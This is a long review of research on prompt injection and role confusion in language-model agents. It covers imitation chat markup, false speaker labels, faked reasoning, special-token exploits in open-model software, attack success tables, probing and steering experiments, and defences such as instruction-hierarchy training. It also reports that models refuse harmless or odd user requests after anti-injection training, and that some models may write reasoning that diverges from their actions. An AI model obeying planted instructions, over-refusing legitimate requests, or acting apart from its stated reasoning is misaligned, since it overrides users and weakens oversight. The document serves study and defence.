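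A much larger study of behaviour also found that position matters, and that its effect depends on the model. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, such as two different rules for capitalising the names in a file. They kept each instruction's wording the same and changed only where it appeared, which role carried it, and whether a text label named its source. They ran most of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations, and collected almost 1.9 million replies.

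When both instructions were in the same message, models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. The Qwen 3 models tended to follow the later message, while the gpt-oss models usually followed the developer message when they acted at all.

Their most surprising result was that, in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, an operator's policy at the start of the conversation won less often in a real system or developer message than the same text did in a labeled user message. This was true in all 26 configurations, by margins of 6 to 49 percentage points. Under the instruction hierarchy, the real system tag should have been an advantage.

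Laddha and colleagues counted which instruction the models followed, but didn't measure who the models identified as the speaker. The study is good evidence that a tag doesn't reliably give text its intended authority, but weaker evidence about how a model identifies a speaker.

Edelman and colleagues tested this more directly by giving each model a conversation, picking out a short passage, and asking whether the message containing it was a tool result. In one version, they put the contents of several real messages inside a single message, so that a passage's style suggested the wrong speaker but no false markup did. In the other, they filled every message with random web text, which removed style as a clue, and added imitation markup that suggested the wrong speaker.

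Edelman and colleagues sort the clues to a speaker's identity into content, which includes style and meaning, and structure, which includes anything that looks like a message boundary. Misleading content hardly ever caused Gemini 3.6 Flash to misidentify the speaker, but imitation markup did. Misleading content caused this error more often in GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that each model uses its own mixture of content and structure, and that the mixture may change with the situation.

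The Gemini result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that style outweighs tags, though the rule may well hold for the four open models in which Ye and colleagues found it. A direct question about who sent a message could also make a model process the message more carefully than it would in the middle of a task, so Gemini may rely on style more than this test suggests. Still, some newer models seem to no longer rely on style but still fail to distinguish real boundaries from imitations.

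### Recognising roles or recognising attacks

A model can ignore an instruction on a web page without working out who wrote it. Ye and colleagues use a distinction from Wang and colleagues (2025) between two ways of resisting such instructions. With role perception, the model recognises the text as tool output, which has no authority to give instructions, and ignores any instruction in it, however it is phrased. With attack memorisation, the model recognises that the instruction resembles attacks from its training, for example because it asks for a file of passwords.

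An odd but harmless instruction could test whether a model recognizes the role of a piece of text or only recognizes attacks. For example, a web page's request for a summary in French doesn't resemble an attack, so we would expect a model to ignore it only if it recognized that the request didn't come from the user.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences depend on memorisation, based on their own experiments and on the gap between models' test scores and their results against human attackers. In late 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that people who kept adapting their attacks eventually succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect scores on standard tests. A test that uses a fixed set of known attacks mostly measures whether a model has learned those attacks. Models have since improved, and developers now test mainly with attacks that adapt. But Ye and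 colleagues cite a May 2026 study in which automated attacks still worked 11% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% on GPT-5.4.

Their two categories don't cover everything. An agent asked to summarise a page might refuse to upload a file because uploading has nothing to do with summarising, even if it had no idea who wrote the instruction and had never seen a similar attack. This judgement about whether an action makes sense is neither role perception nor memory in the usual sense, and it might generalise to new attacks much better than a list of known ones.

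Ye and colleagues would probably reply that this kind of judgement has the same drawback as memorisation, because it applies to everyone. Users sometimes ask for odd things mid-task. A model that can't tell a user's request to upload a file from the same request in a web page has to treat both as equally suspect, so it will sometimes refuse the user. The model then decides what is allowed, rather than the user.

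They see the same problem in how models have learned to resist imitation reasoning. In June 2026 they wrote that the leading closed models could mostly defend against the attack, which had worked on models from late 2025. They think these models still don't perceive roles correctly, but seem to have learned to distrust their own reasoning and to reject a passage because "this doesn't sound like my thinking".

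If that is right, models still identify a speaker by style, only more strictly. This would also make them harder to monitor. Developers and safety researchers read a model's reasoning to find out why it acts as it does, which works only if the model acts on what it has written. A model that treats its reasoning as possibly someone else's may write one thing and do another. In the online discussion, charlescye suspected that heavy training against attacks has this effect, and called it "a bad-for-safety solution".

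The evidence for this explanation is thin. Ye calls it a suspicion and supports it with an anecdotal impression that models that notice tampering with their earlier text also tend to resist injections. More capable models might be better at both. Some distrust of its earlier reasoning could also help a model, since even its real reasoning contains mistakes and can repeat false claims from a web page.

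Role probes could help show why a closed model resists imitation reasoning. If the model identifies roles correctly, the probe should give the imitation a low reasoning score even when the style is convincing. If the model has only learned to flag such passages as suspicious, the score should stay high even though the model refuses. Only the developers could run this test on their closed models.

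## Do false speaker labels and dialogue markup still fool current models?

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues reported that planted text imitating a user's message fooled every model they tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The text was worded like a user's request, and imitation markup made it look like a separate message. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

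### Why training doesn't have to teach the reliable method

Typed text normally can't become a special token, so a model can safely identify a speaker by the role name after the latest special token. Edelman and colleagues designed a two-layer transformer that does this and proved that it never errs in conversations up to a chosen length.

Changing a single number makes the same network follow a much worse rule. A transformer looks back over earlier tokens and scores them, and those with the highest scores have the most influence on its output. Slightly simplified, the score here for the token at position j is:

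score(j) = κj + β(n_j + s_j + ηf_j)

The term n_j is 1 if the token is a role name such as "user" or "tool", s_j is 1 if a real special token comes just before it, and f_j is 1 if an imitation comes just before it. Otherwise, each is 0. The number β is large, κ is small and slightly favours later tokens, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how much an imitation counts.

Suppose β is 100 and κ is 0.1. A tool message begins at position 50, and text inside it imitates the start of a user message at position 80. The real role name scores 5 + 200 = 205. If η is 0, the false one scores 8 + 100 = 108, and the network correctly attributes the text to the tool. If η is 1, the false one scores 8 + 200 = 208, which is higher because it comes later, and the network wrongly attributes the text to the user.

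In a conversation without imitation markup, f_j is always 0, so η has no effect. A network that treats imitation markup as real gives the same results on ordinary conversations as one that ignores it, so training on those conversations doesn't favour either. The proof shows that a model can perform well on ordinary data and still have learned to treat imitations as real, but it doesn't show which rule real models learn.

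A model may also ignore markup and rely on content cues, which are the style and meaning of the text. Ye and colleagues found that these cues can outweigh real tags in open models. The attack by Edelman and colleagues faked both content cues and structure cues, which are the markers and speaker labels, real or imitation, that seem to show where a message begins.

### The same request from a user and from a tool

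Edelman and colleagues first tested the models on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the information the agent reads. For each model, they drew more than 100 random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo's office tasks.

Some of the attacker's tasks are plainly malicious, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger and deleting the evidence. A model might refuse these even if its real user asked. The researchers therefore ran a control in which the user gave the agent the attacker's task directly, after the agent had finished the first one. The table shows how often each model carried out the attacker's task:

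| Model | Planted text asked | Real user asked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, did what the planted text asked 22.0% of the time. This rate alone makes the model look safer than it is, because it did the same tasks for its real user only 34.8% of the time. It therefore followed the planted text about 63% as often as it followed the user. The ratio for Claude Opus 5 is slightly above 100%, but this is within the margin of error, and the researchers doubt that the model really prefers impostors to real users.

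The table has no column for undisguised injections, so it doesn't show how much the disguise added. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) made that comparison on six open models and found that imitation chat templates raised average attack success from 5% to 32% on the AgentDojo benchmark. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, templates combined with role-playing dialogue raised it from 15% to 52%.

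Edelman and colleagues also gave the attacker more freedom than AgentDojo normally does. AgentDojo usually converts tool results into YAML, a plain-text data format, and escapes some characters, replacing or marking them so that they can't act as formatting. In this test, the software passed on any characters the attacker put into a tool result unchanged. The software still split imitation special tokens into ordinary tokens, so the attacker could not insert a real one.

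With the usual YAML output, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, with a ratio of 86.6%, but failed on Claude Opus 5. With JSON output, in which quotation marks and line breaks were escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. These figures are rough, with 95% confidence intervals about 16 to 19 points wide. Still, Opus 5 resisted the attack in YAML but not in JSON, which suggests that it had not learned to rely on the real boundaries.

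The researchers defend the permissive set-up by arguing that an agent should be able to distinguish a tool result from a user's message by the special tokens alone. The set-up is reasonable for testing what the model can do, but it is a poor guide to the risk in a finished product, where a tool may escape its output or another program may check it first.

### When the attacker asks for something ordinary

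An agent in AgentDojo can sometimes resist an attack just by noticing that the request is suspicious. Edelman and colleagues built a simpler test where this would help much less, because they drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool.

The pool had 24 tasks in five settings, such as email, calendars and bank accounts. For each task, the agent had to look something up and then take one action. A user might ask it to read the latest email and add any meeting to the calendar, while an attacker had planted instructions in the email to flag the sender. In another trial, the request to flag a sender might come from the user. An attack succeeded only if the agent completed the attacker's task, so a confused agent that did nothing didn't count.

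The attack succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, 98.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, and 98.5% of the time on Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded only 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though that model had been one of the easiest to fool in AgentDojo. Without an attack, all the models chose the correct action more than 95% of the time.

These numbers differ sharply from the developers' own. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report released with the model, Anthropic gives an attack success rate of 3.70% on one injection test with extended reasoning and no outside safeguards, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was lower still, at 0.93%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded after 15 attempts on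 a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan.

Both sets of results can be right if the models have learned to recognise attacks rather than roles. Such a model has much less evidence of an attack when a false user asks it to flag an email. The simple test included some dangerous actions, such as redirecting future payments, but a real user might want these too. Differences in how the tests passed on tool output could also explain part of the gap.

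The simple test has its own limits, because Claude Opus 5 wrote the tasks and 24 tasks don't cover much of what agents do. The high success rates show how badly models can misjudge a speaker when conditions favour the attacker, but they don't measure the chance that a random web page will take over an agent.

### An imitation compared with the real thing

However, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that common software for running open models can turn typed characters inside a tool result into real special tokens. A standard setting prevents this only for tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models, they found 67 distinct configurations, and in 33 of them the setting did not cover tokens that mark tool calls or tool results.

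This let them measure what a real special token is worth. They gave four open models the same characters in two forms, once with real special tokens and once with the markers broken into ordinary tokens. They also tried plain speaker labels. The attacks came from InjecAgent, where a planted instruction tries to make an agent use a tool the attacker has chosen. These are the success rates for attacks that called a harmful tool:

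| Model | Plain speaker labels | Imitation markup | Real special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 98.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.5% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 85.0% |

Imitation markup was far weaker than real markup on three of the four models, and on Llama and Seed-OSS it was slightly weaker than a plain speaker label. Zhan and colleagues also compared three chat models with their base versions and found that the chat version always responded more strongly to real special tokens. Post-training evidently teaches models that these tokens matter, even if it doesn't teach them to ignore everything else.

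Edelman and colleagues discuss this work but maintain that even recent closed models remain vulnerable to imitations. The two studies tested different models with different attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other. A result from Zhan and colleagues may help reconcile them. When they prevented Qwen3-8B from reasoning before it acted, the success rate of imitation markup fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while attacks with real special tokens became slightly more successful. The model seems to have needed reasoning to interpret the imitation as a new message. If so, models that interpret text better could be easier to fool this way, but nobody has tested this across the models in both studies.

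The weaker results for imitations also give developers little reassurance. When the researchers let an attacker search for substitutes without special tokens, the success rate on each model returned to within 2 to 12 points of the original attack's.

### Different models follow different clues

Edelman and colleagues asked models directly whether a passage came from a tool. Imitation markup fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than markup did. The researchers tried several styles of imitation markup on each model and kept the most effective one, so a poor choice of markup is unlikely to explain the GPT-5.4 result.

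The models that best resisted one kind of clue seemed the most vulnerable to the other. Edelman and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the results changed with the wording of the question.

### What happens when training removes one clue

Developers train models to resist injections. Edelman and colleagues studied what a model learns from that training, using a two-layer transformer small enough to train many times and inspect.

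The network's conversations were strings of random symbols. User and tool messages used different mixes of symbols, so the sender could be identified from the content. Assistant messages used one mix when answering a user and another when answering a tool. The researchers could tell whether the network was treating a message as a user's or a tool's by checking which of these two mixes its prediction was closer to.

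Training had three stages:

1. In pre-training, 90% of the documents ran messages together with nothing between them. The other 10% had role names and ordinary-text boundaries, a little like a play script.
2. In instruction tuning, real special tokens marked every message, and the content always matched the role.
3. In adversarial training, half of the documents contained messages with the wrong role's content, and the network learned to reply according to the true role.

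Only the first stage contained the ordinary-text boundaries that the researchers later used as imitations. The table summarises how the network did on four tests:

| Test | After instruction tuning | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conversation | Correct | Correct |
| Misleading content | Fooled | Correct |
| False structure | Correct | Fooled |
| Both | Fooled | Mostly fooled |

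Before adversarial training, the network identified a sender almost entirely from nearby content. The training fixed this, but the network then relied on the latest role name that seemed to open a message, and it didn't distinguish real boundaries from imitations. That rule worked on every training example because real and imitation boundaries never conflicted there. A three-layer network gave similar results.

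This fits the idea that models carry over habits from plain-text dialogue, since pre-training was the only stage at which the network had seen boundaries marked in ordinary text. But the researchers designed the data that way. A training run without the labelled documents would show whether the imitations depend on them.

Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned a real model, Qwen3.5-27B, on questions about who had sent a message. One version trained on misleading content and the other on imitation markup. They tested both on attacks that neither had seen, and measured how often each identified the sender correctly:

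| Test | Original model | Trained on content | Trained on markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markup | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of other markup | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training the model to ignore misleading content gave it little or no protection against false structure, and vice versa. This supports half of the toy result. The experiment can't confirm the other half, that training against misleading content makes a model more vulnerable to false structure, because the original Qwen already failed every test of false structure and so couldn't do worse. After that training, Qwen improved somewhat on other models' markup.

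The last column shows that the version trained on imitation markup also handled styles it had never seen, including imitations of Qwen's own. Direct training may therefore work well against this weakness, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may solve it entirely. They worry that an attacker would then find another clue that the training had left out. The Qwen test also measured only answers to a question about the sender, so it doesn't show whether the same model would act correctly as an agent.

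### Labels without a disguise

Plain speaker labels can affect a model even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Laddha and colleagues found that an operator's policy did better as labelled user text than in a real system or developer message. The difference may come from the policy's surroundings, rather than from a typed label having more authority than a real tag. Chat templates put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so the real policy was beside them, while the labelled copy came later. In formatting tasks, which had no task tools, the policy did no worse in the real message in any of the 26 configurations.

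The gpt-oss models clearly responded to the real tag. When the policy came after the competing instruction, they followed the policy about 88% of the time if it was in a real developer message, and 54% to 63% of the time if it was labelled user text. This may be because OpenAI trained them to rank developers above users. When the policy was at the start, in the real system message, the Qwen 3 models followed it in only 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later instructions.

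Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a similar split among eight models. Some gave an instruction more weight because it came from the system, some hardly responded to its source, and some followed the system's instruction less often than they would have if both instructions had come through the same channel.

Models sometimes follow a tool result over the user even when the tool result is correctly labelled. When the two conflicted, gpt-oss-120b followed the user in 69% of the replies that obeyed either, and Qwen3-14B without reasoning did so in only 53%. The tool result in these tests was a configuration setting that the agent appeared to have looked up, so the models had some reason to follow it. But if a model already gives tool output this much weight, an attacker doesn't always need to pass as the user.

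The person using the agent would seldom find out about conflicting instructions. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that picked a side in a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict or expressed any doubt. Laddha and colleagues used short, artificial instructions, and longer, more realistic ones changed some of the results. On gpt-oss, for example, putting the instructions in realistic text lowered the success of an operator's policy by 15 to 30 points, even though no message was forged.

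## Does mistaking the speaker cause the hijacking?

Ye and colleagues found that attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeed more often when the model's activations represent the planted text as coming from a trusted role. Two explanations fit this correlation equally well.

Ye and colleagues defend the causal account, in which a convincing style or a false label makes the model mistake the speaker, and the model complies because of that mistake. On the side-effect account, the style or label shifts the activations that a role probe reads and, separately, makes the model more willing to comply. The model would still mistake the speaker, but correcting that mistake would not stop the attack.

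Rewriting the attack can't show which of these accounts is right, because new wording could work in either way. Researchers need to change how the model represents the speaker without changing the text, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### A replication that couldn't settle it

In June 2026 Owain Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, repeated the work on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card. He found the main effects in the same direction, but their sizes didn't match exactly. One of his figures for the effect of style was about 87% at layer 8 of the network but about 67% at layer 12, the layer the original study used.

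Mogford disagreed only about cause. He compares the role probe to a thermometer, which can be used to find out who is ill, although cooling it won't cure anyone.

He paired 16 harmful questions with imitation reasoning, in styled and reworded versions like those in the original study. He then steered the model's activations along the direction the probe uses to recognise reasoning. At first the results favoured the side-effect account, because the two versions succeeded at very different rates even with the same reasoning score. When steering had brought the score to about 93%, the styled version succeeded 75% of the time and the reworded version 25%.

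That result is informative only if the set-up could have changed the model's behaviour at all. To check, Mogford ran a positive control, a change that ought to work. He calculated how activations differed between attacks that had succeeded and attacks the model had refused, and steered along that difference. Steering towards compliance on the reworded passages should have raised their success rate, but it fell from 25% to 19%. Steering towards refusal on the styled passages lowered theirs from 75% to 62%. With 16 questions, these are changes of one question and two. Since a direction built to control compliance had hardly any effect, Mogford could infer nothing from the failure of the reasoning direction, and he withdrew his conclusion.

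*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar negative result for a different signal. Researchers could predict from an agent's activations how settled it was on its next action. But when they steered the agent towards a chosen action, it took that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with random steering. The paper cautions that the signal could still be causally relevant, because nobody knew of a steering direction that worked on that model.

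Mogford then tried a stronger method, activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. When he replaced the activations of the styled passages with those of the reworded ones at three layers, success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size lowered it just as much. The part of the activations that the probe associates with roles was too small to test on its own, and when he amplified it, it had no greater effect than an equally amplified random part (p = 0.6).

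This test was hard to pass because it measured whether attacks stopped working, and almost any damage might spoil an imitation that has to be convincing to succeed. Random damage is much less likely to make a refused attack succeed, so testing for that would tell us more. Patching can also have more specific effects than it did here. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), patching the small model Qwen3-4B with activations from runs that had resisted an attack had a different effect than patching it with random ones, though that study examined the decision to comply rather than role confusion.

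### Two clues and their limits

Mogford thinks two other observations somewhat support the side-effect account but don't settle the matter. About 95% of the difference in activations between the styled and reworded passages lies outside the directions the role probe uses. The probe also stops predicting success when he holds style fixed, for example by comparing styled passages only with each other.

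Neither clue is strong. Rewording a passage changes its vocabulary, rhythm and sentence structure, all of which affect the model's activations. Most of the difference in activations would therefore lie outside the role directions even if the small part inside them caused the whole effect. If the side-effect account is right, the probe should fail within a single style, but it would also fail if the styled passages had scores too similar to predict much from. Charles Ye, posting as charlescye, gave roughly this second explanation.

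Mogford acknowledges other limits. His work covers one model and 16 questions, and part of the gap in reasoning scores came from how he built the imitations. An AI judge scored the replies, although he agreed with it on all 20 cases he checked by hand. He also points out that steering along the probe's direction could at best rule out that direction, because the model might represent the speaker in another way that does affect its behaviour.

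### A good predictor can be a poor lever

A related study from August 2026 by Balp-Straffon and colleagues shows why that last caveat matters. It examined direct conflicts between system and user instructions, such as a system message asking for JSON and a user asking for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of these conflicts. A classifier using the model's activations from just before the reply predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the instructions reached 80%, so the activations contained a good deal more information than those surface features.

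The researchers used three standard methods to find a direction that separates the two outcomes. All three worked, but they produced very different directions. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.02 to 0.30, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

They then steered the model on four of the conflicts, where it followed the system 13.2% of the time without steering. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised this only to 15.6%. The average of four classifiers, each trained on one conflict, gave a direction that raised it to 53.0%. None of the four came close to that alone.

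These percentages count only coherent replies, because incoherent ones could pass the automatic check. With one direction, the check scored the model as following the system 27.6% of the time, although 98.3% of its replies were repetitive loops. The check could also score coherent replies wrongly. In one conflict, the system asked for the present tense and the user for the past tense. The steered model switched to the future tense and told someone who wanted to save money that they would never find a practical way to do it. The check counted this as a success for the system because it found no past-tense verbs.

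So a probe's direction can fail to steer a model even when the model uses the information the probe detects. This makes Mogford's first null result unsurprising on either account. It explains less well why his positive control failed, because he built the control's direction from successful and refused attacks rather than from the role probe.

Edelman and colleagues cite the study as support for the idea that models encode beliefs about where instructions come from, but the support is only indirect. The classifier predicted which instruction the model would follow, and a model could correctly represent who wrote each one and still follow the user's. On two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, classifiers trained on one category of conflict averaged 50% and 56% accuracy on other categories, where guessing gives 50%. If there is a general signal for whose instruction counts, these classifiers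 mostly didn't detect it. The steering results come from Llama alone, and all four conflicts were about format or wording.

### The instrumental-variables reply

In his reply to the replication, charlescye agreed that a probe's directions measure the model's role feature but don't cause the model's behavior. His team got some good steering results at first but found that they weren't robust. But he argued that the paper's causal claim didn't depend on steering, because the paper's design resembled an instrumental-variables study, which economists use when they can't control the cause they want to study.

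Suppose researchers want to know whether a flu jab prevents flu. People who choose to have the jab may look after their health in other ways too, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading. Instead, the researchers send a reminder letter to half of the people, chosen at random. The letter is the instrument. It changes how many people have the jab, but chance decides who receives it. The effect of the jab is then:

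effect = (flu rate with letter − flu rate without) / (jab rate with letter − jab rate without)

If the letter raises the jab rate from 30% to 50% and lowers the flu rate from 10% to 8%, the effect is −2/20. This means the jab cut the chance of flu by 10 percentage points among people who had it because of the letter.

The method assumes that the letter affects flu only through the jab. If the letter also reminds people to wash their hands, the formula counts the effect of handwashing as part of the jab's effect.

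In the agent experiment by Ye and colleagues, the text around the planted command corresponds to the letter, role confusion to the jab, and compliance to flu. The researchers kept the command the same and chose the surrounding text at random, so the design meets the first requirement. Since they measured role confusion before the agent acted, the main rival explanation is a hidden cause of both role confusion and compliance. charlescye argues that such a cause would have to vary with real role tags, respond to false claims about the speaker, and influence compliance. In his view, anything that does all three is either the model's perception of the role or part of it.

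This argument has a gap, because the common cause could be something visible, namely the surrounding text itself. A label that names the user might raise the user score and separately make the command look like something to act on, much as the letter might encourage hand-washing. This second effect wouldn't need to vary with real role tags. One could reply that looking like something to act on is part of looking like a user's message, but then "role confusion" would cover almost anything that makes a model treat text as an instruction, and the claim that it causes compliance would be much less informative.

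The labels may also have had an effect separate from role confusion. In the paper's regression, a command that the surrounding text attributed to the user had about 4.4 times the odds of success of one with the same user score that was attributed to a tool. If the labels worked only through role confusion, and the probe measured that perfectly, the label should have made no further difference. The regression can't show whether the probe missed some of the role confusion, which is plausible for a simple classifier that uses one layer, or whether the labels also worked in some other way.

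The reply is even weaker for imitation reasoning, where the experiment relies on rewording passages, and charlescye concedes that this experiment is "fundamentally more fuzzy". The reworded passages might have failed for a reason unrelated to roles, such as looking more like ordinary jailbreaks.

### Moving a command from "tool" to "user"

In August 2026 another group of researchers tried steering, this time on the user role. They asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page containing a planted command to send out a private file. A label attributed the command to the user in one version of the page and to a tool in the other. The researchers recorded the activations on the words of the command at layer 11, averaged them for each version, and subtracted the tool average from the user average to get a vector pointing from "tool" to "user".

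They added the vector at increasing strengths to the version labelled as a tool's, then let the agent continue its task. A role probe three layers later confirmed that the model's representation had changed. A vector less than half the size of the activations was enough to raise the user score to nearly 100%.

The attack's success rate rose from near zero to nearly 80%, with 50 runs at each strength. A random vector, tested in 20 runs at each strength, did not have the same effect. When the researchers subtracted the tool-to-user vector from the version labelled as the user's, the success rate fell to almost zero.

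Mogford had looked for an intervention like this, strong enough to change behaviour and more specific than a random disturbance. It also made a failing attack succeed, which is unlikely to happen by accident. For this model and this kind of attack, the result rules out the simplest side-effect account, in which the activations that differ between "user" and "tool" do not influence compliance.

It is less clear that the vector worked by changing the model's representation of who was speaking. The vector contains every average difference between the command's activations under the two labels. If the user label also made the command seem more urgent, the vector would include that difference too. The study therefore has part of the same problem as the instrumental-variables argument.

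A random vector is also a fairly easy control to beat, since it probably doesn't correspond to anything the model uses. A tougher comparison would be a vector that makes the model more obedient to everyone. In *Who is In Charge?* (2025), Zeng tried to strengthen a model's obedience to the system over the user, and found that steering changed its output "in a role-agnostic way". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes a similar risk with jailbreaks, where vectors for many different properties can change the success rate because they overlap with a direction that controls refusal.

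The August study didn't steer towards the reasoning role. Its researchers expected a vector built from labels to have little effect there, because style affects what the model perceives as reasoning more than tags do. It is therefore still unclear whether imitation reasoning works because the model mistakes it for its own thoughts.

### Beyond one model

The main causal experiments, by Ye and colleagues, Mogford and the August team, all used gpt-oss-20b, but the correlation also appears in newer Qwen and Gemma models. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* adapted a role probe to measure how much planted text resembled a system message in those models. The probe distinguished successful attacks from harmless text with an AUC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, and failed attacks from harmless text with an AUC of 0.63 and 0.76. A measure of how far the model's attention had shifted away from the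 user's instruction did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89. These results fit both accounts because the study did not change the models' activations.

The causal account has done less well where researchers have intervened on other models. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) compared gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B. Steering along a direction between "user" and "tool" changed how often attacks succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, in line with the August study, but steering of comparable strength had no such effect on Qwen3-30B. The user score also predicted attack success at all 12 layers examined on gpt-oss-20b but didn't predict it on Qwen3-30B. Russinovich concludes that the role reading is "a model-specific correlate".

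*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines role slightly differently, as whether a piece of text is a request to carry out or material to work on. The researchers could read this role from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B even when quotation marks and other formatting gave no clue. Steering along their role direction cut attack success on Qwen from 46% to 26% in a purpose-built test. But it had little effect in AgentDojo's more realistic Slack tasks, where attacks on Llama succeeded 32.5% of the time without steering and 31.6% with it. Steering along a direction built from successful and failed attacks lowered that rate to 19.5%.

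Yu and colleagues also found that their role direction could control a simple choice between a weather tool and a calculator. Copying only the part of the activations along that direction from one prompt to another changed 82% to 98% of the choices at the later layers they tested. But both prompts were genuine user requests, so they almost certainly didn't differ in role. The direction apparently carries other information too, which is a reason to be cautious about any vector named after a role.

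These null results are more informative than Mogford's, because in both studies another direction did reduce attacks on the same model. They don't prove that role confusion is irrelevant to those attacks, since a better role direction might have worked. But a model can obey instructions in a web page while correctly representing it as a web page. If Qwen3-30B does this, teaching it to recognise the speaker would not be enough to stop the attacks.

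## Which defences work, and against which form of hijacking?

Developers can defend against role hijacking by changing the model's training, the format of its input, its activations while it reads, or what the software lets it do afterwards. Most published defences protect the model's judgement of who is speaking, but many of these do not protect its persona.

| Defence | Protects the persona? | Protects against a false speaker? |
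|---|---|---|
| Training a model to rank instructions | Partly | Partly |
| Marking every token with its role | No | Yes, in principle |
| Detecting a mismatch between roles | No | Yes |
| Weakening instructions in tool results | Not against the user's own frame | Yes, indirectly |
| Activation capping | Yes | No |
| Limiting an agent's permissions | Only limits its actions | Only limits its actions |

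### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In the first, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and put them in messages of different rank. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher-ranking one, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They treated every instruction on a web page as a conflict.

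Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks. The model also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

This training protects a persona only when a higher-ranking message has set one. If a developer has set up a car-sales assistant and a user tries to turn it into a gardening helper, the two instructions conflict and the model follows the developer's. If there is no system message, no higher-ranking instruction conflicts with a user's story frame, and the model has to rely on its own rules of conduct.

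OpenAI's more recent work states the rule mathematically. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with the set B₀ of all possible replies and go through the roles from highest to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy role i's instructions, then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply belongs to both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system message specifies a single sentence, the user asks for French, and a web page specifies three paragraphs. The model should reply with one French sentence, which satisfies the first two instructions, and ignore the web page's instruction because it conflicts with the system message. Taken literally, though, the formula would also let a web page set the language to French if nobody else had mentioned one. That is more permissive than OpenAI's Model Spec, which gives tool output no authority by default.

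Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. A second model wrote the lower-ranking messages that conflicted with higher-ranking ones, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised them. The tasks were easy, such as including a given word or writing valid JSON, so that failures would result from the conflict rather than the task's difficulty. A short program checked each reply, which made it harder for the model to earn rewards by exploiting a lenient judge.

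The model's average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal set of prompt injections, it went from resisting 44% to resisting all of them. It also did better against fake system messages, a type of attack the researchers had kept out of its training. It got somewhat worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

Some of the exercises penalised the model for refusing harmless requests that looked forbidden. The model's average helpfulness score on safety tests was 77.3% with the full training and 61.3% without these exercises.

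### What the training actually teaches

A better score doesn't prove that a model has learned to tell roles apart. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* with a GPT-3.5 model they had trained on data based on the work of Wallace and colleagues. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and an extra line lifted the restriction. The model should obey that line in the system message, because developers may change their own rules, but ignore it when it comes from a user.

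| Where the extra line was | Refusals before training | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|
| User message | 100% | 99.8% |
| System message | 74% | 99.2% |

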